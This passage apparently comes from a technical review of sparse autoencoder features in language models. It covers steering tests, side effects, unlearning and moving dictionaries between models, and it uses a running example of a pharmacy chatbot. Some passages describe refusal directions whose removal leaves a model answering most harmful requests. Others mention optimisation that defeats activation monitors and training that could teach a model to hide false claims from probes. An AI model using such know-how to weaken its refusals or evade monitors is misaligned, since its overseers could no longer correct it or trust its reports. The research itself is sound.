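The choice of labels also made the task easier for other methods. Prompts scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on random Neuronpedia labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. They argue that this can't explain the whole improvement, because the gap between features and prompts in the concept rating mostly closed. They also found that the latents their procedure selected steered better than random ones even with the original Neuronpedia labels, so the gain came partly from better selection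 and partly from better labels.

The comparison with LoRA is less reliable. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA scores from AxBench, where it was trained on the Neuronpedia concepts, and didn't train it on the tags. If the tags are also easier for LoRA to learn, it would score higher on them. The comparison with prompts is fair because they tested prompts on the same tags and instructions, and prompts scored higher.

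Jørgensen and Hansen also say that they set a separate strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one for all of them. But in the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept, so this difference can't explain much of the improvement. The newer study did use more instructions to choose each strength, which should make the choice more reliable.

Both papers rely on a language model's ratings, which can be wrong. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a feature tagged "cavalry", the steered model explained an ambiguous sentence about a chicken by talking about a horse, and the judge model gave the explanation 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students generally gave higher ratings than the judge, but the trial found no clear bias towards one steering method.

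Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend their method for everyday products. They think steering is mainly useful for checking what a feature means. That use is closer to the original purpose of the Golden Gate experiment than to the pharmacy's plan.

### Comparing an SAE with a supervised dictionary

A low steering score could mean that an SAE has learned poor directions, or that no single direction could steer the model as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) distinguished these explanations in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* by building a dictionary from known answers and using it as an upper reference point.

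They used a task that other researchers had already analysed closely in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The earlier work had shown that the model keeps track of the repeated name, the other name and which of them comes first. Makelov and colleagues calculated a vector for each possible value of these attributes. The vector for "Mary", for example, is the average activation on prompts where Mary is the right answer, minus the average over all prompts. To change the answer from Mary to Mike, they edited the activation:

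a′ = a − u(Mary) + u(Mike)

They then ran the model on a prompt that actually contained Mike, copied its activation across, and checked whether the edit led to the same prediction. This tests control more strictly than AxBench does, because every edit has a known correct result.

For the SAEs, they allowed a similar edit that removed one latent and added another. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because otherwise an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and positions would pass by overwriting everything at once, without giving separate control over any name or position.

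SAEs with the older design did much worse than the supervised dictionary. The newer Gated and TopK designs came close, especially when Makelov and colleagues chose the latents whose removal and addition best reproduced the target activation. Choosing latents by how well they matched an attribute, which is closer to choosing by label, worked less well. So a dictionary can contain latents that steer well but that people would miss if they chose by label.

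These conditions were unusually favourable, because the SAEs that came close had been trained on sentences from this one task, and those sentences follow a fixed template. Among older-design SAEs, those trained on ordinary text did even worse than those trained on the task. To build a similar reference for the chatbot, the engineer would need pairs of replies that differ only in whether they state a dose. The difference between the average activations of the replies with a dose and those without would be a supervised direction that is easy to compute. If the dosage latent does much worse than that direction, the problem is the dictionary. If both fail, a different SAE probably won't help.

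### A steering test for the pharmacy

Almost all of these scores come from making a model say more about something, which doesn't guarantee that the same method can make the pharmacy's chatbot say less. Turning up a "hair" latent can make a model mention hair, but setting it to zero has no effect where it is already inactive, and other latents may still lead the model to mention hair. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs did well at preventing a model from using regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, in its code, but the engineer still has to test suppression directly.

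The following procedure combines rules that the studies used separately:

1. **List the behaviours first.** The engineer writes down everything the pharmacy wants to change, such as stating doses, recommending brands or guessing at diagnoses, before searching the dictionary. This fixes the list against which failures will count.
2. **Choose latents by their effect.** Labels and activity on example replies can supply 20 or so candidates for each behaviour. The engineer then sets each candidate to zero on a first set of questions and keeps the ones that reduce the behaviour most. For a behaviour the pharmacy wants more of, the output score is a cheap first filter. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) proposes a similar screen for features likely to have stable, contained effects.
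3. **Set the strength on a second set of questions.** The engineer tries several values for each latent, including no steering at all, and fixes the best one before the final test. The unsteered replies show how often the model would have met the target anyway.
4. **Compare with a prompt on a third set.** The engineer gives the same new questions to the steered chatbot and to an unsteered one with an instruction such as "Never state a dose; refer the customer to the leaflet". Someone who doesn't know which version wrote each reply rates them all. A supervised direction and a random latent at a similar strength are useful extra comparisons.
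5. **Report every behaviour on the list.** The results should include the behaviours with no candidate latent, those where no latent had a useful effect, and those where only a damaging strength worked.

The third step uses separate questions because the best score among several strengths tends to be too high. Suppose a latent would score 0.30 at any strength, but each measurement on a handful of questions has a typical error of 0.10. If the engineer tries 14 strengths and the errors are independent, the best one will score about 0.47 on average. On new questions, it would average 0.30. As with detection, the final score also shouldn't come from the questions used to choose latents.

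The size of the final test depends on the claim it has to support. The pharmacy's target was to cut the share of replies that state a dose from 40% to below 5% on 500 new questions. If 24 replies stated a dose, the share would be 4.8%, which meets the target on those questions, but the true rate could easily be above 5%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the engineer can accept at most 16 replies that state a dose.

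A prompt may well pass the same test. The latent would then need some other advantage, such as still working when customers try to talk the chatbot out of its instructions. AxBench didn't measure that, so the engineer would have to add such conversations to the third set and run both versions on them.

If four of 12 behaviours pass, the pharmacy can steer those four and use prompts for the rest. The written claim should state that steering worked for four of the 12 behaviours the engineer tried, and name the other eight.

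## Measuring side effects and the effects of pressure on the feature

A latent can pass the steering test and still be unsuitable because of its side effects. The pharmacy's chatbot might stop stating doses but also start giving the wrong opening times, or stop warning customers that two medicines are dangerous together. These errors would not show up in ratings like AxBench's, because a wrong answer can be fluent and relevant, so the engineer has to look for side effects deliberately.

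### Sweeping the strength

Pharmacologists test a drug at several doses and record the benefit and the harm at each. The doses that help enough without doing too much harm form the therapeutic window. Mechanistic Validity applies this idea to features and complains that researchers have rarely tracked fluency or factual accuracy at each steering strength, or found the weakest setting that reliably works. For the pharmacy, a sweep could go like this:

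1. List what must not change. Some items should be close to the target, such as prices, pack sizes and "take with food". Others should be far from it, such as opening times and simple arithmetic.
2. Decide how much loss is acceptable on each item.
3. Measure the target and every item on the list at each strength, from no steering up to a strength that clearly breaks the model.
4. Find the weakest strength that meets the target and the strongest at which every other item stays within its limit. The usable range lies between them, if there is one.
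5. Repeat the sweep with a random latent. Damage that both latents cause probably comes from the size of the push and not from the concept.

In the fourth step, a small test can easily miss a real loss, so finding no significant loss isn't enough. Suppose the engineer asks the same 500 questions with and without steering. With steering, twenty answers change from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, a net loss of 2 percentage points. The typical error in that figure is √30/500, or about 1.1 points, so the true loss could be from zero to about 4 points. If the pharmacy can tolerate a loss of at most 3 points, it needs a test with more questions.

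### Side effects inside the usable range

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early sweep of this kind, in which researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths between −20 and 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and dropped sharply outside that range.

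Side effects still occurred within the range where the exam score was stable. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily fire on text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the model's choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration itself changed it by only 3.9%. Some broad effects were welcome, such as those of a "multiple perspectives" feature, which lowered several kinds of bias at once without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

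These figures are noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers. They also compared 29 features on 11 kinds of bias, for a total of 319 combinations. Even if no feature had any effect, about 16 combinations would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. An off-target effect found in such a search needs a second test on new questions.

Tuning on a single benchmark causes a similar problem. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues reduced bias with directions computed from labelled examples instead of an SAE. They tuned the directions on BBQ, the bias test Anthropic had used, and improved scores on it by an average of 12.8%. Scores on StereoSet, another bias test, improved by 1%.

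### Losing general ability

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They looked at which latents fired while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, tested them, and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals. These are the results of clamping it at two values:

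| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58% | 6% | 69% | 83% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 70% | 18% | 68% | 84% |
| Latent clamped at 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% | 70% |
| Latent clamped at 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% | 36% |

In early trials, the model's replies mostly didn't change until the clamp went above 10. At 10, the model had already lost about 10 points on MMLU, which left almost no usable range. The model gave wrong answers to the exam questions rather than refusing them, and at the higher setting it chose option C far more often than any other.

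To test whether safety itself conflicts with ability, O'Brien and colleagues steered with a latent for Western philosophy, and the exam scores could fall even further. They also found a similar trade-off in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The damage therefore seems to come more from this way of steering than from the concept of refusal. O'Brien and colleagues had held the latent at a high value throughout, even on harmless requests, and they suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a request as possibly harmful.

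### Removing hazardous knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, intervened more selectively, changing a latent only on tokens where it was already active. They aimed to make two small Gemma models fail multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that the unmodified model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

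For one question about antibiotic resistance in bats, they varied the value of a latent that activates on text about mutation and natural selection. With the latent set to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. The probability began to fall when the value was between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model preferred a wrong answer just as strongly. Its accuracy on unrelated exam questions did not drop until the value went below −30. This single question therefore had a usable range, but the range didn't include zero, the value used in ordinary ablation. The pharmacy's plan to set its dosage latent to zero could fail in the same way.

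The near-certain wrong answer is also weak evidence that the model has forgotten the information. A model that had forgotten it would guess, and would be right in about 6 of the 24 orders of the answer choices. Farrell and colleagues raise the possibility that the edit replaces the old information with something else, and they leave open whether replacing it is better than removing it.

Clamping 10 to 50 SAE latents at once in Gemma 2 2B could remove about as much knowledge as RMU, an existing method that fine-tunes the weights. Clamping hurt performance on unrelated exam questions more than RMU did, but hurt the prediction of ordinary web text less, so which method looks better depends on how side effects are measured.

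Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the latents' own directions mattered. They kept the chosen latents as triggers but pushed the model's activations along the directions of random latents. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge than using the latents' own directions. In the older Gemma 2B, it worked about as well, which suggests that the latents in that model mainly detected the topic and that any large push would spoil the answer. The weights of both models still contained the knowledge.

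*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) argues for clamping latents only under a condition, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastive SAEs to make the removal more selective. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) intervenes while the model runs. This can protect a chatbot served through a website, but not a model that anyone can download and run without the SAE. CRISP (Ashuach et al., 2025) addresses that weakness by fine-tuning the weights to suppress the chosen latents permanently.

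### Scoring a feature as a controller

In their October 2026 study of a self-driving planner, Gagvani and colleagues used four measures to turn the results of a sweep into a decision about a latent. For each latent, they took the 64 recorded scenes on which it fired most strongly, raised its activation in three steps, and recorded six statistics of the planned path, such as braking and sideways movement.

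- Effect size is the average change in the target statistic at the highest strength, divided by that statistic's normal standard deviation.
- Monotonicity is the rank correlation between strength and response. It is 1 if every increase in strength increases the response.
- Consistency is the share of scenes that respond clearly in the same direction as the average.
- Selectivity is the target's share of the latent's total effect on all six statistics. A latent that affected all six equally would score 0.17.

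The control score multiplies the four together, ignoring signs. These are the best latents for four of the statistics:

| Target | Effect size | Monotonicity | Consistency | Selectivity | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap between the two best candidate paths | 3.03 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1.44 |
| Braking | 0.72 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Sideways movement | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
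| Curvature | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.11 |

One weakness of the product is that a very large effect can make up for poor selectivity. The latent in the first row has the highest control score, but its total effect is 3.03/0.60, or about 5 standard deviations, of which about 2 fall on statistics other than the target. For sideways movement, the same calculation gives an off-target effect of less than 0.1 standard deviations. Someone who wants few side effects should set a separate minimum for each measure and a limit on the total off-target effect.

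The selectivity score also covers only the six statistics that the team recorded. The planner worked on recorded scenes, so the car's altered path never affected the scenes that followed. The test would therefore miss a small steering error that grows over several seconds of driving. A chatbot has the same problem in long conversations, where each altered reply becomes part of the text it reads next.

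The study also adds evidence that a latent's natural correlations poorly predict the effects of changing it. Gagvani and colleagues compared each latent's natural correlation with a statistic to the effect of raising the latent on that statistic. The two had the same sign for 57% of latents for braking and only 40% for curvature.

Running full sweeps on thousands of latents takes a lot of compute. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* tries to forecast the results from properties such as how close a latent's decoder direction is to its neighbours'. It measures stability, meaning whether steering changes the output in the same direction in different contexts, and collateral spread, meaning how many downstream latents change relative to the size of the effect. In GPT-2 Small, latents predicted to steer cleanly were more stable and had less collateral spread.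 In Llama 3.1 8B, they had less spread but were not more stable. Spread was 0.21 for the latents predicted to steer most cleanly and 0.28 for those predicted to steer least cleanly. The best predictor also differed between models, so this kind of screen can shorten a list of candidates but doesn't replace the sweep.

### Why strong edits have side effects

Clamping a latent at −20 when its current value is 5 subtracts 25 times its decoder direction from the activation. Every setting that worked for Farrell and colleagues used a negative value, which the SAE never produces. The later layers then process activations unlike any in training.

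Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions commonly produce activations that differ from the model's normal ones, which they call divergence. Even an SAE's reconstructions without steering differed measurably from the normal activations. Whether divergence matters depends partly on the later layers. If they don't respond to changes in that direction, the output is unaffected.

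In harmful cases, the edit activates a part of the network that is otherwise silent, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. In their example, a unit reads four numbers and computes

u = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network receives two classes of input. Class A consists of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is zero on all four. To turn a B input into an A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now fires at 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network then outputs "A", as the researcher hoped, but only because of a unit that plays no part in recognising A normally.

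This would mislead someone who wants to know how the network recognises A. The pharmacy might not care, as long as the chatbot stops stating doses. But a hidden pathway can also cause what Grant and colleagues call a dormant change, which has no visible effect until the context changes. They add a second signal to the example, which normally has to exceed 1 to switch the answer to a third class, C. After the edit, 0.75 is enough. A test in which the signal stayed below 0.75 would not reveal the change. The pharmacy should therefore repeat its sweep on long conversations, other languages and unusual requests, though no test can cover every context.

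An edit can be harmful without moving the activation far from its normal range. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether this distance reveals harmful edits by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which edits had depended on them. Among edits that produced the intended answer on a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest normal activation had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. The edits that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to normal activations than the others.

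A better test reruns the edited model while holding each later neuron within the range seen in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. This identified the planted pathways with an AUROC of 0.82 or more when those pathways drove individual neurons outside the normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. First projecting the later activity onto normal patterns helped in some of these cases, but Liu and Chen consider the problem unsolved. Their edits were replacements and added directions, not clamped SAE latents, so the figures may differ for features.

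Some of the edits were also trained to produce the right answer. On the same task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their range, 81% to 100% of the trained edits' successes relied mostly on those pathways, an unintended route to the right answer.

### Score inflation in schools

Teachers and students can also find unintended ways to raise test scores. A test covers only a sample of a subject. When scores decide bonuses or a school's reputation, teachers have a reason to spend more time on the kinds of question that appear in the test and less on the rest of the subject. Scores then rise more than students' knowledge of the subject does, which the education researcher Daniel Koretz calls score inflation.

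Koretz and colleagues (1991) studied a large American school district that had switched to a new maths test. Third-graders' scores fell by about half a school year at the switch and recovered over the next four years. When the researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, the results were about half a school year lower than when it had been the official test. Students had improved on the new test, but the gain did not carry over to another test of the same subject.

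Comparing official scores with scores on a second test that carries no stakes is now a standard way to look for inflation, and the same check works for a feature. Suppose the pharmacy penalises the dosage latent while training its next chatbot, and the share of replies on which the latent fires falls from 38% to 3%, or 35 points. Pharmacists who read the replies find that the share stating a dose has fallen from 40% to 22%, or 18 points, so about half of the apparent improvement is inflation.

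### Features in training

Some methods use features in training without rewarding the model for a low or high value. In July 2025, Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT. They wanted to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They found directions related to the unwanted concepts, some of them from SAEs, and removed these from the activations throughout fine-tuning:

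x′ = x − (x · d)d

Here d is a direction of length 1. In the small example from the start, removing the direction turns (3, 4) into (0, 0), while setting the latent to zero left (0.3, 0.4). With the directions missing during fine-tuning, the model has to learn the task without them. Afterwards, the model runs normally. CAFT cut misaligned answers about tenfold without making the models worse at the task they were trained on.

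Casademunt and colleagues judged success by the models' answers rather than by activity along the removed directions, so the result doesn't depend on those directions keeping their meaning. CAFT also puts less pressure on a feature than a penalty does, because training doesn't reward lowering the feature's value. But if the unwanted concept helps with the task, the model can still learn it through the remaining directions.

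Using a feature as a reward puts it under direct pressure. In early 2026, Goodfire published reinforcement learning from feature rewards, a method it used to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. The features were supervised probes, not SAE latents. They estimated from activations whether a claim was false, and training rewarded the model for correcting or withdrawing such claims. The trained model was 58% less likely to make false claims when it ran with the probes, and it kept its scores on standard benchmarks.

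The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. Training therefore can't inflate the result by changing how the frozen copy represents a false claim. It can still teach the new model to write false claims in a form that the probes miss, so the result needs an outside check of the facts. Other experiments have shown that optimisation can defeat monitors that read a model's activations without removing the unwanted behaviour.

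If the pharmacy trains on its dosage latent, it can check for drift at regular intervals during training. Pharmacists should mark a fresh sample of replies without seeing the latent's values. The engineer should also run the current model on a fixed set of old replies that state doses. The text of these replies never changes, so if the latent fires on fewer of them, the model's activations have moved away from what the latent detects, and the drop is not a sign of better behavior.

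The engineer can train a new linear probe on the current model's activations to check whether they still contain the dose information. If the probe finds doses that the latent misses, the model still represents them, but in a way that the latent no longer detects. The engineer should then stop using the latent as a penalty and go back to the last model version on which the latent matched the pharmacists' judgments.

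## Carrying a feature over to another model

The pharmacy's dosage latent comes from a dictionary trained on one version of one model. When the developer updates the model, or the pharmacy fine-tunes it on its own chats, the engineer has a dictionary for the old version and activations from the new one. Training another dictionary takes a lot of compute, and the new dictionary may not contain the same latent, as the comparisons across random seeds showed. Keeping the old dictionary avoids retraining, but its labels may no longer apply.

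### A translated test

Schools make a similar assumption when they translate a test. Suppose the school with the 40-question placement test produces a Spanish version. On the English version, a student's average score is 5 + 4 × skill, with skill measured on some scale. The Spanish word problems are harder to read, which lowers every student's score by three points, to an average of 2 + 4 × skill. If two students both have a skill of 5, the one who takes the English version scores 25 and the one who takes the Spanish version scores 22. With the cut-off at 24, only the student who took the English version starts algebra.

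Within each language, the scores still rank students correctly and predict later grades as well as before, so neither check would reveal the problem. The translation has broken measurement invariance, the property that a score means the same thing in two populations. Invariance requires that people with the same skill have the same distribution of scores in either group.

Only the constant changed here, so a cut-off of 21 for the Spanish version would fix the problem. If the 4 had changed too, a one-point difference would represent different amounts of skill in the two languages. And if the Spanish questions mainly tested reading, no adjustment to the scores would help.

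A model update can weaken a latent or change what it responds to. If the dosage latent fires at 60% of its former strength after an update, a reply that used to score 0.7 scores 0.42, which is below the alarm's threshold of 0.5. The latent still ranks replies as well as before, so lowering the threshold to 0.3 fixes the problem. If the latent now fires on prices instead of dosages, changing the threshold won't help.

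The engineer can run the same text through both versions of the model and compare the latent's values token by token. This is a big advantage over the school, whose testers can't observe a student's skill directly and have to match students using other imperfect measures.

### Four meanings of "transfer"

When researchers say that an SAE transfers to another model, they can mean at least four things:

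| What transfers | How to test it on the new model | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Measure how well the SAE rebuilds the activations | Different latents may be doing the work |
| Labels | Check that the latent fires on the same kind of text | It may fire too weakly for the old threshold |
| Detection | Measure missed cases and false alarms on new replies | Later layers may respond differently to the latent's direction |
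| Steering | Change the latent and measure the effect and side effects | The latent may no longer detect the concept |

Good reconstruction on the new model doesn't guarantee that the latents' labels still apply. Suppose the old model represents dosage along (1, 0) and formality along (0, 1), and the new model swaps them. A dictionary with one latent for each direction reconstructs both models' activations perfectly, but both labels are wrong for the new model. Reconstruction can also get much worse while both latents detect exactly what they did before, for example if the update adds a large constant to a third coordinate that neither latent reads.

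### From a base model to a chat model

A base model is trained only to predict text, and developers fine-tune it on conversations to get a chat model that follows instructions. Many public dictionaries were trained on base models, so people who study chat models often use those dictionaries.

In 2024, researchers tested this by training separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three small models and then swapping them. They replaced the activations in the middle of each model with an SAE's reconstruction and measured the loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token less well. These are their results for Mistral-7B Instruct on ordinary text:

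| What the later layers receive | Loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| The original activation | 1.70 | |
| The chat SAE's reconstruction | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| The base SAE's reconstruction | 1.80 | 60.9% |
| Zeros | 10.37 | |

The usual summary is the share of the loss "recovered" compared with zeros. For the base SAE, this is

(10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 8.57 / 8.67 ≈ 99%

The chat SAE also gets about 99%, but zeros are as weak a comparison here as they were for GPT-4. Compared with the original activation, the base SAE adds 0.10 to the loss, about a quarter more than the 0.08 added by the chat SAE. The base SAE also leaves 39% of the variance unexplained, compared with 31% for the chat SAE.

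For the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base SAE gave a lower loss than the chat SAE (3.23 against 3.42) but explained less of the variance (59.2% against 76.1%). On Mistral's own answers to about 50 instructions, both SAEs did much worse than on ordinary text. The loss rose from 0.16 to 0.46 with the chat SAE and to 0.49 with the base SAE. Both SAEs were trained on ordinary text, so part of the problem was the kind of text rather than the change of model.

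The borrowed SAEs reconstructed the largest activations so poorly that the researchers left them out of the figures above. These activations are far larger than the rest but make up less than 1% of the total, and they occur mostly on the marker that opens a text and on some early line breaks. With them included, the base SAE explained only 32% of the variance in Mistral-7B Instruct. In the Qwen chat model the figure was −160%, which means that always guessing the average activation would have been more accurate than the reconstruction.

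Transfer failed for Gemma v1 2B even without the outliers. The chat SAE raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 3.19, but the base SAE raised it to 10.12. The researchers attribute this to an unusually large difference between the model's base and chat weights.

A little fine-tuning repaired the borrowed SAE. After training on just 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, the base SAE explained 65.4% of the variance with outliers included, compared with 69.4% for the Mistral chat SAE, which had trained on 800 million tokens. However, fine-tuning can also change what activates each latent and what it adds to the reconstruction. The researchers didn't check whether the latents were still as easy to interpret, and they didn't try the repair on Gemma.

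They concluded that people could probably use base SAEs to interpret and steer chat models. That was a reasonable guess, but their experiments measured only reconstruction and loss. They didn't test any labels or steer with any latents.

### Whether latents keep their meaning

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* examines individual latents as well as reconstruction. It applies existing SAEs to a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on maths and a version of Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code. For each model, it correlates each latent's values on the same text before and after fine-tuning.

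| Measure | Mistral, maths | Gemma, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity of old and new activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Loss added by the SAE, before and after fine-tuning | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.51 and 4.21 |
| Average correlation of a latent's values | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Dead latents, before and after fine-tuning | 0.8% and 0.6% | 48% and 0.1% |

The Mistral latents mostly kept their firing patterns. In the Gemma model, nearly all the dead latents became active, though the ones examined fired only weakly. About 10% of the ordinary latents still had a correlation above 0.8, even though the SAE as a whole had stopped working. These latents might still be usable as detectors, but nobody checked their labels. Both comparisons used general text rather than the maths or code the new models were meant for.

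The project's first results seemed to show that the latents' effects had survived too. For each latent, the project compared which next tokens the decoder direction promotes in the old and new models, and the average correlation for Gemma was 0.95. According to a later correction, a high correlation was almost inevitable because the comparison used the same SAE decoder directions for both models, and the model's final step had barely changed. The test would have given a high score even if the new model no longer used those directions.

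In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a dictionary can still reconstruct activations well after its latents change roles. They applied SAEs trained on base models to the chat versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Moving to chat text and a chat model increased the unexplained variance by only 7 to 8 percentage points, and by much less for Qwen.

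They then ran identical text through each base and chat pair and kept the tokens on which the two activations clearly differed (a cosine similarity below 0.9). These made up about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of latents that fired in both models by the number that fired in either. The average ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Since 100 latents fire on each token in these SAEs, a ratio of 0.1 means that the two models share about 18 of the 100, and 0.5 means about 67.

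These figures overstate the change for text as a whole, because they leave out the tokens on which the models agreed. Some of the changes could also involve latents that barely fire. But the figures show that a latent can stop or start firing on a given text while the reconstruction stays good.

Galichin and colleagues tested whether this matters for control by studying refusals in Gemma-2-2B. They listed the latents in the base SAE that fired more on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, making one list from the chat model's activations and another from the base model's. Only 5 of the top 64 latents were on both lists. They then combined the latents on each list to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. This direction is the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

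Removing the chat list's combination reduced the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base list's combination reduced it only to about 70%. Adding the chat list's combination on harmless requests produced refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% of the time for the base list's.

The 2024 guess was therefore partly right, since directions from a base SAE can control a chat model. But latents selected by their behaviour in the base model were poorly suited to the chat model. This may be partly because the chat prompts ended with special formatting markers that the base prompts lacked.

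Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how well an SAE preserves the refusal direction. The reconstructed direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original when they used a base SAE for Gemma-2-2B, and 0.98 when they used the same SAE after further training on chat data. In a reconstruction of length 1, the part perpendicular to the original direction therefore has length 0.51 with the base SAE and 0.20 with the further-trained one.

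On the model's own answers, the base SAE added 0.13 to 0.18 to the loss, depending on the layer, four to seven times as much as the chat SAE. The percentage of loss recovered again obscured most of this difference, at 98% to 99% for the base SAE and 100% for the chat SAE.

The layer can matter even more. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. At five of the six layers they tested, the base SAE worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned model as one trained on that model. At the deepest layer, it raised the loss far more, especially while the model was writing answers. This is a problem for steering, because Dream's steering scores in the same study were highest at that layer. Wang and colleagues tested the swap only by reconstruction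 and loss, so whether labels or steering carry over at the other five layers remains unknown.

### Moving a dictionary to a larger model

An update may also replace the model with a larger one. The old SAE can't even read the new activations then, because they contain more numbers. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, get round this with two affine maps, each of which multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant. If x is the small model's activation on a token and y is the large model's activation on the same token, the maps are

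x ≈ Py + p

y ≈ Qx + q

Training adjusts the maps so that each predicts the other model's activation, with a penalty if mapping an activation to the other model and back doesn't recover the original.

To use the small model's SAE on the large model, the engineer would map y down, apply the SAE and map the result back up. Putting the first map into the encoder's formula gives

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (Py + p) + cᵢ) = max(0, (Pᵀeᵢ) · y + (eᵢ · p + cᵢ))

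where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged. The second map then acts on the decoder's output:

ŷ = Q(b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …) + q = (Qb + q) + f₁(Qd₁) + f₂(Qd₂) + …

Both results have the form of an ordinary SAE, so the three steps combine into a new dictionary for the large model that needs no further training. Latent i reads the direction Pᵀeᵢ and writes the direction Qdᵢ.

The new dictionary can't represent every direction in the larger model's activations, however. Suppose the small model's activations have two numbers, the large model's have three, and Q turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₂, 0). The decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), and every other decoder direction also ends in zero. No latent can change the third number, however many latents the dictionary has. In general, the transferred directions span at most as many dimensions as the small model's activations have.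 For a transfer from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, the limit is 512 of 768 dimensions.

This is one reason the transferred dictionaries were much less accurate. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42 between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.17 to 0.52 for the Pythia pair. Starting further training from a transferred dictionary still saved 30% to 50% of the compute needed to reach a high level of accuracy on Pythia-160M.

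Detection carried over better than reconstruction. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on a few of the small Pythia model's latents and applied them unchanged to the transferred latents in the larger one. On most of eight datasets, these classifiers did clearly better than ones built on random latents, though not on the datasets about programming code or language. Retraining them on the same transferred latents brought them close to the accuracy achieved with an SAE trained on the larger model. The transferred latents still held the information, but the old weights and thresholds no longer suited them, as with the cut-off on the Spanish test.

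For steering, they transferred directions that make a model answer English prompts in another language. These were differences between average activations on text in the two languages, not SAE latents. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B answered in the intended language:

| Language | Direction computed in the 9B model | Direction transferred from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
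| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues divide the second figure by the first, cap the result at 1, and find that most languages end up near 0 or near 1. The cap makes this split look cleaner than it is. French, for example, gets a 1 because the 9B model's own direction hardly worked. But the raw success rates are also split, with the transferred direction working more than half the time for 6 of the 20 languages and at most 4% of the time for 12.

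The languages that transferred well tended to be common on the web. The maps were trained on web text, which may have included too few examples of rarer languages for their directions to transfer well. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the training text lacked the special markers used in chat prompts. A pharmacy that used such a map would want to train it partly on its own chats.

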